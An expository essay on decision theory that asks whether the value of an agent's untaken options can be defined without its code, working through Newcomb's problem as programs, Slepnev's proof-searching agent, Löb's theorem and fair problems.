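# Can we say what an agent could have done without knowing its algorithm?

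## What does it mean to ask what an agent could have done?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose among its options. In most versions, the agent lists its options, works out what would happen under each, and takes the one with the best result. At most one of those options becomes real, and the rest enter the calculation through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had gone differently.

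Counterfactuals about choices are problematic in a deterministic world, where the present state and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) connects this problem to free will. A citizen who votes for X seems to have made a choice only if she could have voted for Y had she wanted to, but determinism appears to allow only the vote she cast. Some philosophers conclude that she could not have voted for Y, while others look for a sense in which she could. Even if there is such a sense, a decision theorist still needs to assign a value to the vote she did not cast.

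In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment. The procedure will select exactly one action. Which other actions "could" it have taken, and what would the environment have been like if it had taken them? They set the first question aside by assuming that the list of actions is given, and find that the second is still hard.

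One could score an action by the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes it. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, so the formula divides by zero for an action that the agent certainly won't take. Real agents seldom know in advance what they will do, which usually avoids the division by zero, but the score can still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, it has probably malfunctioned and would pay a good deal for a reset. The best action's score therefore mostly reflects the damage from the rays rather than the merit of the action.

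### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, reduces the setting to two programs. The agent program, `agent()`, takes no input and returns an integer that stands for an action. The world program, `world()`, runs `agent()` somewhere in its code and returns a utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is. Both programs are deterministic, and `agent()` has access to the source code of both. The task is to write an `agent()` that makes `world()` return as high a number as possible across many different worlds, without knowing beforehand which one it will face.

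His example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. One box holds 1,000 dollars. A second, closed box holds either 1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes, and a predictor has put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the thousand behind. With a predictor who never errs, the whole story fits in a few lines:

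```python
def world():
    small_box = 1000
    big_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    if agent() == 2:
        return big_box + small_box
    return big_box
```

An output of 1 means taking only the closed box, and 2 means taking both boxes. The world program runs the agent program and uses its output in two places, known as call sites. The upper call represents the predictor, who runs the agent program to learn what the agent will do, and the lower call represents the agent's act. If each call could return either output independently, there would be four combinations.

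| | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Predictor expects both | 0 | 1,000 |

Only the top left and bottom right can occur. The other two would need `agent()` to return different numbers at the two call sites, and a deterministic program without inputs cannot do that.

Suppose the agent program returns 1. Then `world()` returns 1,000,000, and this pair of programs will never produce any other number. To judge whether 1 was a good choice, we need another number to compare that with. The choice looks excellent if we move diagonally in the table, to 1,000, but if we move along the top row, to 1,001,000, the agent has given up a thousand dollars. Running the code can't tell us which comparison is right, because no run ever reaches either cell.

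However, the programmer has already made one substantive judgment by writing `agent()` twice, which treats the prediction and the act as the same computation. If the predictor worked from, say, the agent's age and profession, the programmer would need a different line of code, and the diagonal would be much less appealing.

### Changing the input and changing the output

Some questions about what a program would have done are entirely harmless. Take a function that decides what to pack:

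```python
def pack(forecast):
    if forecast == "rain":
        return "umbrella"
    return "sunglasses"
```

Suppose the forecast is rain and the function `pack` returns "umbrella". What it would have returned if the forecast had been sun is an input counterfactual. Anyone can find the answer by running `pack("sun")`, even if the forecast is never sun.

In an output counterfactual, we ask what would have happened if the function had returned something different on the same input, such as "sunglasses" on a forecast of rain. The code makes `pack("rain")` equal "umbrella", so the supposition contradicts the code and there is no such run to inspect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare this to arithmetic, saying that a function can no more return a different output on a given input than 6288 + 1048 can equal anything other than 7336. The agent in Newcomb's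 program takes no input, so every question about what else it could have done is an output counterfactual.

One way to avoid this problem is to edit the function and run the edited version, which gives a definite answer, but about a different function. Whether it also answers the original question depends on what else in the world is tied to the original function. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used some other decision function in place of its own. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has made a prediction about the function the agent really uses. To keep that prediction consistent with the imagined act, the agent has to suppose that the predictor treats its real function as though it behaved like the substitute, which is another output counterfactual.

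### Three ways to read "if"

The usual formula for the value of an act contains an "if". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student calculates the value of studying by multiplying the probability that she passes *if* she studies by the utility of studying and passing, then adding the corresponding product for failing. Much of the disagreement in decision theory is about what this "if" means.

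In logic, the material conditional treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false. For an agent that returns 1, the sentence "if `agent()` returns 2 then `world()` returns 1,000" is therefore true, and it stays true if 1,000 is replaced with five billion. This seems hopeless for ranking untaken options, although Slepnev's proof-searching agent gets surprisingly far with it by considering which conditionals it can prove. Ordinary counterfactuals work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would metabolize food" and "if Janis Joplin were alive today, she would drive a Mercedes-Benz". Both halves of both sentences are false, yet the first sentence is true and the second, given what Joplin thought of consumerism, is false. The truth of a counterfactual therefore can't depend only on the truth of its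 parts.

A causal counterfactual changes the act and its effects, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, a commenter called Benja describes this with a function `step(state)` that takes the state of the world and returns its state an instant later. We take the state at the moment of decision, replace the agent with a version that has decided on X, and run the physics forward. This involves no contradiction because the altered agent is part of the input to `step`, so the causal reading turns an output counterfactual about the agent into an input counterfactual about physics.

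Benja identifies a problem with the causal reading, which changes one agent and holds the other fixed. Suppose two identical deterministic agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. Defecting is therefore better for any *p*, so both copies defect and get 1. But in half the cases this comparison considers, the two copies act differently, which cannot happen. Many decision theorists accept the result and hold that defecting is rational even against one's own copy, while Soares and Fallenstein think this is plainly a mistake.

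A logical counterfactual asks what would be the case if a computation had a different result, so that every copy of it and every accurate prediction of it changed too. This gives the diagonal in Newcomb's table, where the prediction matches the choice, and mutual cooperation between the copies. But the "if" part is logically impossible, which makes the statement a counterpossible, and people disagree about whether there can be a coherent theory of counterpossibles. Benja grants in a comment that it is far from obvious what such a supposition means.

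Three decision theories will come up repeatedly, and they differ mainly in which of these comparisons they make.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking both boxes because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which Dai (2009) asked what follows if an algorithm S returns Y instead of Z on input X. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later form, in which the agent scores every policy (a complete mapping from possible inputs to actions) and then applies the best one to the input it receives.

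Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats a choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An agent that follows FDT chooses the output that would yield the best outcome. When it compares outputs, it treats a competent prediction of its choice as changing along with the choice, so it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The two sides rarely disagree about who ends up with the money. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares, discusses a variant with transparent boxes and concedes that almost everyone who takes just one box leaves with a million. It still calls taking both the rational choice, because doing so guarantees a thousand more than taking one. The review compares the choices along a row of the table, where the boxes' contents are fixed, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare them along the diagonal, where the prediction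 matches the choice.

### The separability claim

This dispute doesn't arise for many problems. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. A route's length doesn't depend on who or what proposes it, so there is a best route, and we can measure how far any program falls short of it. A commenter under Slepnev's post had hoped to find something similar for decision problems like Newcomb's, an abstract description of the best solution that practical methods could then approximate. Slepnev's construction made the commenter doubt this was possible, because in it "what would happen if I did X" depends so heavily on the algorithm that makes the decision.

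The hope is that we can define what would follow from each of an agent's options without referring to the agent's code. We will call this the separability claim. Someone who rejects it will say that an option's value depends on the algorithm, but this can mean quite different things.

Saying that we need to know an agent's algorithm can mean that nobody can work out the value without knowing the code. Dai describes a program that never runs S but runs another subroutine, S′, which returns the same output as S on every input. The choice of output for S affects that program too, but someone who has read only the world program may have no way of noticing. The limit is on what the evaluator knows, because one can define the set of subroutines that agree with S on all inputs without quoting S, but still have to read S to find out which subroutines belong to it.

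On one reading, a definition of what an agent could have done has to mention the agent's code. Slepnev's agent searches for proofs of what each output would imply, and assigns each option the value that the search finds. This definition refers to the agent's workings, but the evaluator need not know them. Slepnev points out that in Newcomb's problem, the relevant proofs can be completed without inspecting the source of `agent()`.

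Or it can mean that the value changes when the code changes, even though the output stays the same. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that picks the alphabetically first action, and a predictor who rewards exactly the agents that follow it. Two agents could then take the same action for different reasons and receive different rewards. They call such problems unfair, because a fair problem's outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that dilemma. Slepnev had made a similar distinction in the comments to his post. If `world()` inspects the agent's source, no agent can do well in every world, because some `world()` could penalize that specific agent.

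The separability claim concerns definitions, so an evaluator's ignorance does not threaten it. The claim fails for any problem in which two agents with the same output receive different payoffs because their code differs, since a definition that leaves out the code cannot assign them different values. It remains contested for fair problems, which include Newcomb's problem on Yudkowsky and Soares's account. For that problem, it is still an open question what justifies assigning a payoff of 1,000 to two-boxing when the program one-boxes.

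Soares and Fallenstein want a precisely defined process that takes a problem description and identifies the best available decision. They say nobody could run it, but it would show that we understand what a good decision is. They add that someone who can't state what it means to find the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics for finding it in practice. Taken at face value, this presupposes that the options have values before anyone has specified an agent, as routes have lengths. Within a page, however, they describe the input to the process as "an environment and one of the agents within", which makes the agent part of the problem. This is a weaker demand, because it lets the standard mention the agent's code, as long as the standard does not simply repeat the agent's own conclusions about its options.

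If even the weaker demand fails, we can still evaluate agents to some extent. A reply in the same comment thread points out that one can plug different agent programs into `world()` and compare the numbers it returns. The agent program is then an input to the world program, so the comparison is no more problematic than asking what `pack` does when the sun is out. It would show that a program that takes one box ends up with 1,000,000 and a program that takes both ends up with 1,000. This doesn't by itself show that the second program had a better option and passed it up, which is what people ordinarily mean when they say that an agent chose badly.

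## How can an agent that knows its own code still compare its options?

An outsider can compare agents by plugging one program after another into `world()`, but the agent can't do this because it is the program already plugged in. It knows its own source code and that of `world()`, and it needs a number for each output it might return, including the ones it won't return.

Two obvious ways of getting these numbers fail. If `agent()` runs `world()`, then `world()` calls `agent()`, which runs `world()` again, and neither program ever finishes. If `agent()` instead starts by proving what it will return, say 1, it can then prove "if `agent()` returns 2 then `world()` returns U" for every number U, because a material conditional with a false "if" part is always true. It would then have no way to tell a good alternative from a bad one.

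Slepnev avoids the first problem by having the agent prove things about the two programs without running them. His solution to the second depends on a limit to what any formal system can prove about itself.

### The proof search

The agent reasons in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every step of a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, will do, because numbers can encode programs and the steps of their runs. Written loosely, the agent program looks like this:

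```python
def agent():
    found = []
    for text in all_texts(MAX_LENGTH):
        if proves_implication(text):      # agent()==A implies world()==U
            A, U = read_conclusion(text)
            found.append((U, A))
    return max(found)[1]
```

The function checks every text up to a maximum length and keeps each one that is a valid proof of a statement of the form "`agent()==A` implies `world()==U`". It then returns the A paired with the largest U. The search always ends because the number of texts is finite. It could end without finding such a proof, and when a commenter raised this, Slepnev suggested returning zero or a random action.

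In Newcomb's problem, the search finds what it needs almost immediately. Suppose that `agent()==2`. The upper call site then sets the closed box to 0, the lower one adds the small box, and `world()` returns 1,000. Now suppose that `agent()==1`. The upper call site puts 1,000,000 in the closed box, the lower one leaves the small box behind, and `world()` returns 1,000,000. This gives two theorems:

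- `agent()==2` implies `world()==1000`
- `agent()==1` implies `world()==1000000`

The agent picks the larger number and returns 1, so it takes only the closed box.

Both proofs use only the fact that the expression `agent()` has the same value wherever it occurs, not the code inside `agent()`. No single assumption about that value leads to 1,001,000, so the agent compares payoffs along the diagonal of the payoff table.

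Slepnev agrees that the method is completely impractical, since an alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10^340 texts of 200 characters. He meant it only to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider alternatives to what it does.

It is surprising that this works, because the agent does not return 2, so every implication that begins with `agent()==2` is true, including "`agent()==2` implies `world()==5000000000`". If the search had found a proof of that implication, the agent would have taken both boxes and received 1,000. An agent that acted on arbitrary true implications therefore couldn't reliably choose well. Slepnev's agent acts only on implications it can prove, so we need a reason to think that it can't prove this one.

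### Why each option gets only one payoff

A commenter under Slepnev's post explained the argument. Suppose that besides the theorem about 1,000, the search finds a proof that "`agent()==2` implies `world()==2000`". Together, the two theorems show that `agent()==2` implies 1,000 = 2,000, a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a few more lines prove that `agent()==2` implies a payoff of five billion. That exceeds 1,000,000, so the agent returns 2.

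But now `agent()==2` is true, and the formal system can prove it by writing out the agent's run step by step. Together with the two theorems, this proves unconditionally that 1,000 = 2,000. So the agent could have found two payoffs for taking both boxes only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

More generally, if the system is consistent, each action has at most one provable payoff. Let x be the action the agent returns and y one that it rejects. If two different payoffs were provable for y, every payoff for y would be provable, including one higher than anything found for x, and the agent would have returned y. If two different payoffs were provable for x, `world()` would have two different values, since the system can also prove that the agent returns x. In Newcomb's problem, the two easy theorems already give one payoff for each action, so no other payoffs are provable.

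The proof of the five billion is longer than the two proofs it combines, so if the proof of a second payoff only just fits within the length limit, the agent might not find the proof of the five billion. This can't mislead the agent in Newcomb's problem, though. Once it has found the easy theorem about returning 1, it will return 2 only if it finds a theorem that says "if I return 2, I get at least 1,000,000", or some larger amount. Returning 2 would make the "if" part of that theorem true, but `world()` would return 1,000, so the system would have proved something false.

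Slepnev's argument relies on this last step. The theorem with the largest U must be correct because the agent makes its premise true by acting on it. So the agent always gets at least the best payoff it can prove for any option. However, this does not protect the agent from a proof that assigns a good option a low payoff, since the agent then rejects the option and never tests the theorem. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes a similar agent that takes 5 instead of 10 in this way.

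### Why the agent can't use this argument itself

We have more or less proved that the agent returns 1. The agent has the same source code, but it cannot repeat our proof, because we assumed that the proof system is consistent and the agent cannot prove that. If it could prove that it returns 1, it could also prove that it does not return 2, conclude that returning 2 implies a payoff of five billion, and take both boxes.

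This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which holds for any consistent system with enough arithmetic in it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) derives it from Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Let P be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that 0 = 1 is not provable, or in other words, that the system is consistent. So a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

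To know what it will return, the agent has to know that the rest of the search won't turn up a higher number. The two easy proofs only establish what the agent can find. Because the list of texts up to the limit is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove by checking each one that none is a proof of something better. But a proof that records this whole search would be vastly longer than any text on the list, and therefore far over the limit.

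The agent could not use a shorter proof of its own action either. If it found a proof that it returns 1, with a few lines to spare, it would use those lines to prove a payoff of five billion for returning 2, and then return 2. More generally, as a commenter under Nesov's follow-up post observed, an agent that proves it will take an action and has room to extend the proof does not take that action. The proof's conclusion would then be false, so a consistent system contains no such proof.

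A failed attempt to simplify the construction shows how much depends on this. One of Slepnev's commenters tried to replace the program with a few axioms, including one for utility maximization. Under these axioms, the agent either returns 1 and gets 1,000,000 or returns 2 and gets 1,000 (numbering the actions as in this report). By the maximization axiom, if one action implies a higher payoff than another, the agent does not take the other. It follows that the agent does not return 2, and so returns 1, which looks like a proof of the right answer.

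However, once the system has proved that the agent does not return 2, it can also prove that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000,000,000. The maximization axiom then rules out returning 1, so the axioms contradict each other. The axiom applies to every true implication, including vacuous ones, whereas Slepnev's program acts only on implications it has proved. The reply that pointed out the contradiction recommended keeping the maximization axiom out of the theory the agent reasons in. An agent that is still working out what depends on its decision must not treat that decision as known.

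Slepnev later objected to the length limit, which he called a "magic constant" because nothing in the world program determines what it should be. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), he gives the agent access to an imaginary device that can tell whether any program halts, and therefore whether a statement has a proof, however long. Under a new rule, the agent immediately takes any action that the system proves it won't take. If the system proved two different payoffs for the same action, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. A system that proves only true statements therefore proves at most one payoff for each action, so no limit on proof length is needed.

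### Controlling a program that has no parameter

Engineers usually start from a formula that gives the outcome as a function of something they can adjust. If a room's temperature depends on a valve setting, they look for the best setting. `world()` has no adjustable part, because it takes no input and its code fixes what it returns. The calls to `agent()` don't reliably play that role either, because we could replace each call with the full code of `agent()`, and then no single element of the program would stand for the action.

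Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) argues that it is a mistake to supply the missing valve. He considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the world program receives the agent's action as a parameter:

```python
def world3(action):
    small_box = 1000
    big_box = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    if action == 2:
        return big_box + small_box
    return big_box
```

Here, `agent2()` is the predictor's own program. It returns the same output as `agent()`, though their code may look nothing alike. The natural way to find the best action is to try `world3(1)` and `world3(2)`. Since `agent2()` returns the same thing both times, action 2 comes out 1,000 ahead, whatever the prediction is. This compares the actions along a row of the payoff table, as causal decision theory does. We gave no argument for comparing them this way, and it follows only from how we wrote the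 function.

To avoid this, Nesov replaces the parameter with `agent()` and has the agent work out from scratch how the result depends on what it returns. If it can prove that `agent2()` and `agent()` return the same number, the two theorems about 1,000 and 1,000,000 follow as before, and the agent takes one box. A comment under Slepnev's post goes further by having the world program call `agent1()` and `agent2()` while the agent knows its own code only as `agent3()`. The agent would then not appear in the world program, so it would have to infer every connection between its output and the payoff.

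Soares and Fallenstein describe a rival approach that represents the problem as a graph, with links for logical as well as causal dependence. Whoever sets up the problem has to add the logical links, and Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't yet clear how to do this. Nesov's agent needs no such graph, but it misses any dependence it cannot prove.

Nesov defends the odd-sounding claim that the agent controls a number that was fixed all along. The agent usually cannot infer whether a statement like `agent()==1` is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. Any implication that begins with `agent()==1` then yields a fact about the world program. He calls the conjunction of the two theorems in Newcomb's problem a "moral argument" for returning 1. One of the two must be vacuous, and the agent can't prove which, but the theorem about the action it takes is never the vacuous one.

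This is a weaker kind of control than turning a valve. As a commenter observed, when the agent proves that returning 1 implies 1,000,000 and then returns 1, it has in effect discovered that `world()==1000000` was true all along. The agent's code partly determines that value, but the agent doesn't change it from another value.

Nesov concludes that a decision problem needs to define only the actual world program and the utility it returns, not what would happen under the options not taken. The 1,000 for taking both boxes never occurs, and he treats it as a by-product of how the moral argument is constructed.

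### What the theorem about the rejected option means

If so, the payoff assigned to the rejected option needs some other justification, and a commenter under Slepnev's post doubted that it has one. Suppose the search proves that returning 1 implies a payoff of 5 and that returning 2 implies a payoff of 1,000. The agent returns 2, and `world()` returns 1,000. But this doesn't show that `world()` would have returned 5 if the agent had returned 1. The commenter thought that claim had no clear meaning, except that the search had found the theorem.

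We can check the theorem about the chosen action by running the code. No run could confirm the theorem about the other action, but it is still true because its "if" part is false. It would also be true with any other number in place of the 5, but the agent can prove it only for the 5.

The commenter showed how this could break a closely related algorithm, though they did not think it broke Slepnev's. Suppose an agent uses a function to assign a probability to each implication, and then maximizes expected utility. The world program returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 otherwise. The function gives 99% probability to "returning 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "returning 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by returning 1. Both implications are true, the first because the agent never returns 1, so we can't fault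 the function for putting high probability on falsehoods.

This is awkward for the separability claim, which says that we can define what each option would lead to without mentioning the agent's code. In Slepnev's construction, the payoff of a rejected option is whatever the agent's search finds for it. Changing the axioms may change what the search finds, even if the agent still returns the same action. Rewriting the world program without changing what it computes could also change the result, because a finite search may find a proof about one version but not the other. The halting-oracle model removes the limit on proof length, but Slepnev still describes the agent's choice as optimal relative to its formal system.

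A defender of separability can reply that the original form of Newcomb's problem doesn't require the search. We could replace both calls to `agent()` with 1, then with 2, and compare the results. Slepnev concedes that his method adds little to this when the call sites are easy to see. But the reply doesn't cover the version with `agent2()`, where somebody has to decide that the predictor's program changes along with the agent's.

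When we ask what would have happened if the agent had returned a different number, we shouldn't assume that everything with the same output as the agent would change too. These programs take no input, so having the same output means only returning the same number. Suppose that the agent returns 1 and that the world program also contains a function that counts the Earth's moons, which returns 1 as well. We don't want to conclude that if the agent had returned 2, the Earth would have had two moons.

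The proof search handles this correctly. The agent may be able to prove that `agent2()` matches its own output without knowing what either returns. To prove that the number of moons matches its output, it would have to prove that it returns 1, which it can't do. So the limits on what the agent can prove about itself determine what varies with its choice and what stays fixed. A definition that never mentions the agent's code would have to separate the two in some other way. Slepnev's construction doesn't show that this is impossible, but it suggests that the agent's reasoning does more than discover values that existed independently of it.

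### Slepnev's hope and its limit

Slepnev hoped that results like his would someday remove the need for separate theories of counterfactuals, such as those based on modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. If a deterministic program can compare its options using only ordinary proofs and material conditionals, perhaps counterfactuals don't require a special kind of conditional.

One commenter thought he was giving up too much. People can't see their own source code, so they can suppose "if I did A" and "if I did B" without contradicting anything they know. They also know a lot about what their acts would cause, and they have deduced very little of it. The commenter wanted logical counterfactuals to supplement physical ones, not replace them. I think this is right about ordinary decisions.

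 Slepnev's agent gets its knowledge of consequences for free, because the source of `world()` contains all the physics there is.

Slepnev's method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and he warned that an agent that tried to reason about another agent in the same way would "fail miserably". If an agent proves an inflated payoff for one of its own options, it takes that option and the proven payoff turns out to be false, which is why a consistent system contains no such proof. But the agent can't choose another agent's action. If agent A proves that agent B will not cooperate, A can prove anything about what would follow if B did, and nothing A does will expose the error.

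Two copies of the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal payoffs can reason as in Newcomb's problem, and both cooperate. If the payoffs differ slightly, each player needs a proof that the other's choice will match its own. That requires showing that the other's search won't find something better, which raises the consistency problem again. *AI cooperation in practice*, an earlier post by Slepnev, avoids this with programs that cooperate if they find a proof that both return the same value, but these programs never compare payoffs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to show that two copies of another proof-searching program cooperate. It doesn't establish what would have happened if one of them had done something else.

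## When is the value of an option fixed without the agent's code?

Slepnev's agent gives a rejected option whatever payoff its own search can prove. In many other problems, an option has a value before anyone starts searching. The travelling salesman problem is the standard example. According to *traveling salesman problem meets complexity theory* (2020), Karl Menger defined it in the 1930s and noticed that the obvious shortcut of always going to the nearest unvisited city can miss the shortest tour.

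A travelling salesman starts in a town at kilometre 0 of a straight road and must visit three others before returning. One is 3 km to the west, and the other two are 2 km and 8 km to the east. If he always drives to the nearest unvisited town, he goes 2 km east, 5 km west, 11 km east, and then 8 km home, for a total of 26 km. If he visits both eastern towns first, then the western one, and returns, he drives 22 km. Always choosing the nearest town makes the trip 4 km longer, and we can work this out without knowing what program he used to plan it.

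The shortest route exists even if nobody can find it. *In pursuit of the traveling salesman* (Cook, 2017) describes a Procter & Gamble contest with 33 cities, for which apparently nobody in the country could produce a route and guarantee that it was the best. There are about 10^35 round trips through 33 cities, too many to check, but each one had a length and at least one was the shortest.

A function `length(route)` takes a route as its input, so we can find how long a rejected route would have been by running the function on that route. If decision problems came with a similar function from options to payoffs, the separability claim would be true of them, and an agent's algorithm would matter only for finding the best option.

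### A request for the same in decision theory

The commenter who brought up the travelling salesman under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* was asking for such a function. Slepnev needed three tries to parse the first explanation and still misunderstood it. He thought the commenter meant that his agent compares choices when it might sometimes be useful to compare the programs that lead to them. The commenter then used the salesman example to explain that, without such a function, there was no obvious way to rank practical methods by how close they come to the optimum.

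Slepnev answered that most, and perhaps all, proofs of "if I did X, utility would be U" don't use any facts about how the agent works. They only require finding where `world()` calls the agent, so he saw no obstacle to comparing heuristics. He asked for an example of a decision problem where the best solution is hard to find but heuristics help.

The commenter replied that the proof search is unnecessary if the world depends on the agent only through easily identified call sites. We can replace every call to `agent()` with a constant, run the result, and choose the constant that gives the highest number. The commenter had hoped for applications to game theory, where the rest of the world may depend on the agent's source. Any practical agent would need a heuristic in place of the proof search, and it would help to know what that heuristic approximates.

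Slepnev largely agreed, except when `world()` calls a second program that provably returns the same value as `agent()`. He also suggested something more realistic, a "listener" that accepts proofs from outside, for example by reading game theory books, instead of searching for them.

When we can see where the world calls the agent, the constants do everything the commenter asked for. In Newcomb's problem, a heuristic that takes both boxes falls 999,000 short of the optimum in the same sense that the salesman's shortcut falls 4 km short. This stops working in Slepnev's exception.

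### The same output under another name

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 1 means cooperate and 2 means defect:

```python
PAYOFF = {(1, 1): 2, (1, 2): 0, (2, 1): 3, (2, 2): 1}

def world():
    return PAYOFF[agent(), other()]
```

Suppose someone made `other()` by renaming the variables in `agent()` and rearranging its loops in ways that never affect the result. A short proof then shows that the two programs return the same number, without showing which number it is.

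If we substitute constants for the call to `agent()` and leave `other()` alone, we get these payoffs:

| | `other()` returns 1 | `other()` returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `agent()` with 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Replace `agent()` with 2 | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 in both columns, so an agent that reasons by substitution defects. An agent that uses the proof of equivalence cooperates, because if `agent()==1`, then `other()==1` and the payoff is 2, whereas if `agent()==2`, then `other()==2` and the payoff is 1. Since `other()` does whatever `agent()` does, two programs that reason from the equivalence get 2 each, instead of the 1 each they would get by substitution.

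This case is also a counterexample to the "perhaps all" in Slepnev's reply. In Newcomb's problem, the proofs use only the fact that `agent()` has the same value wherever it occurs. Here, proving that the two outputs match requires comparing the two programs, and therefore examining how the agent works.

Substitution has another defect, which even unlimited computing power would not fix. Suppose we edit `world()` so that it calls `agent()` a second time instead of calling `other()`. Because the two programs return the same number, `world()` returns the same payoff as before. But substitution now replaces both calls, so it gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and it recommends cooperating instead of defecting. The value it assigns to an option therefore depends on how the programmer wrote the opponent's half of the game.

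A defender of separability can repair this by making the list of call sites part of the problem. If the problem-setter declares that `other()` counts as a call to `agent()`, each option again has a definite payoff, defined without mentioning any code. Someone still had to read both programs to draw up the list, and needed a standard for what counts as a copy. But someone also has to supply the salesman's table of distances, and we don't usually consider that a defect in the problem.

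### Fair problems

Some worlds make the payoff depend on the agent's source code, and no agent can do well in all of them. For any agent program, we can write a world that compares the player's source with that program's and returns 0 if they match and 1,000,000 if they don't. The program gets nothing, while a copy with one variable renamed gets the million. The original program didn't choose badly, since no output would have earned it more.

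Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only fair problems. To make this exact, let W(*a*) be the number that `world()` returns when *a* is the agent program. The problem is fair if W(*a*) = W(*b*) for any two programs *a* and *b* with the same output, or with the same policy if the agents receive inputs.

A problem can be fair even if it involves reading the agent's source code. Newcomb's problem is still fair if the predictor reads the code only to work out how many boxes the agent will take. But a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own text is unfair, because the payoff for cooperating depends on the agent's code. A copy of that program cooperates and gets 2, while a one-line program that always returns 1 also cooperates but gets 0.

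In a fair problem, the value of an option can be defined as the payoff of any program that returns it. All such programs get the same payoff, so we can use one that only returns that option. This is the strongest case for the separability claim, because the definition covers Newcomb's problem as well as the travelling salesman problem and is no more mysterious than running a function on a new input.

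### Grading programs instead of actions

The definition relies on plugging different agent programs into `world()` and comparing the results. The commenter who proposed this pointed out that we can tell where `world()` ends and `agent()` begins even if the agent can't, since otherwise it would be unclear what a decision problem is.

The comparison directly gives a value to programs, even when the problem is unfair. In the world that penalizes one particular text, the program with that text scores 0 and its renamed copy scores 1,000,000. Both scores are valid, but they don't determine what either program should return. If the problem is fair, we can also assign the programs' value to the output they share.

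However, W takes the agent program as an input, and the agent's actual world program takes no inputs. To convert the world program into W, we have to decide what else changes when we substitute a new agent program. Suppose that in the game above, `agent()` and `other()` both return 1, so each gets 2. We could replace `agent()` with a program that always defects and keep `other()` as it is, in which case the defector gets 3. Or we could also replace `other()` with a rewritten version of the new program, in which case the defector plays another defector and gets 1.

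Both problems are fair, because in the first every program faces the same opponent, and in the second the opponent always returns the same output as the program. In both, the original `agent()` plays against the original `other()` and gets 2. The game that takes place therefore belongs to two fair problems, and defecting would have been better in one but not in the other.

The organizer of a tournament can fix the value of each option by announcing the rules, but an agent that plays a single game has no such rules to consult. Treating the choice of program as the agent's real decision doesn't help either. One commenter had long seen the problem as ordinary decision theory with whole agent programs as the possible actions, but realized from Slepnev's post that this view already presupposes some notion of what the chooser could do. We would need to say what would happen if the chooser picked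 another program, and whether its copies would pick that program too.

### Editing the agent and running physics forward

Perhaps physics determines what changes and what stays the same. Benja's recipe is to edit the agent's state at the moment of decision and run physics forward. This doesn't require the agent's code, because it doesn't matter what leads the agent to its decision. It is a sensible way to find out whether somebody who left home at nine would have caught the train if she had left at eight.

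The recipe compares complete futures, which is better than crediting an act with everything it causes. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example by the philosopher Brian Hedden. You want a window broken and see that somebody else's rock is about to break it. If you throw a rock too, yours will deflect the first one and hit the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no reason to throw, since the window breaks either way and throwing takes effort.

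But when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy in another room, the recipe ranks defecting above cooperating, because editing the agent in one room doesn't affect the other room.

Defenders of CDT know that the copies will act alike. They accept the recommendation because they think an agent should ignore whatever lies outside its causal control, as Gallow explains, and nothing the agent does now will influence the other room. David Lewis, one of CDT's founders, complained that the rival theory recommends acts because they would be good news about matters the agent can't affect. On this view, cooperating with a copy makes that mistake. The agent would be pleased to learn that it had cooperated, because the copy must have cooperated too, but cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and has no effect on the copy.

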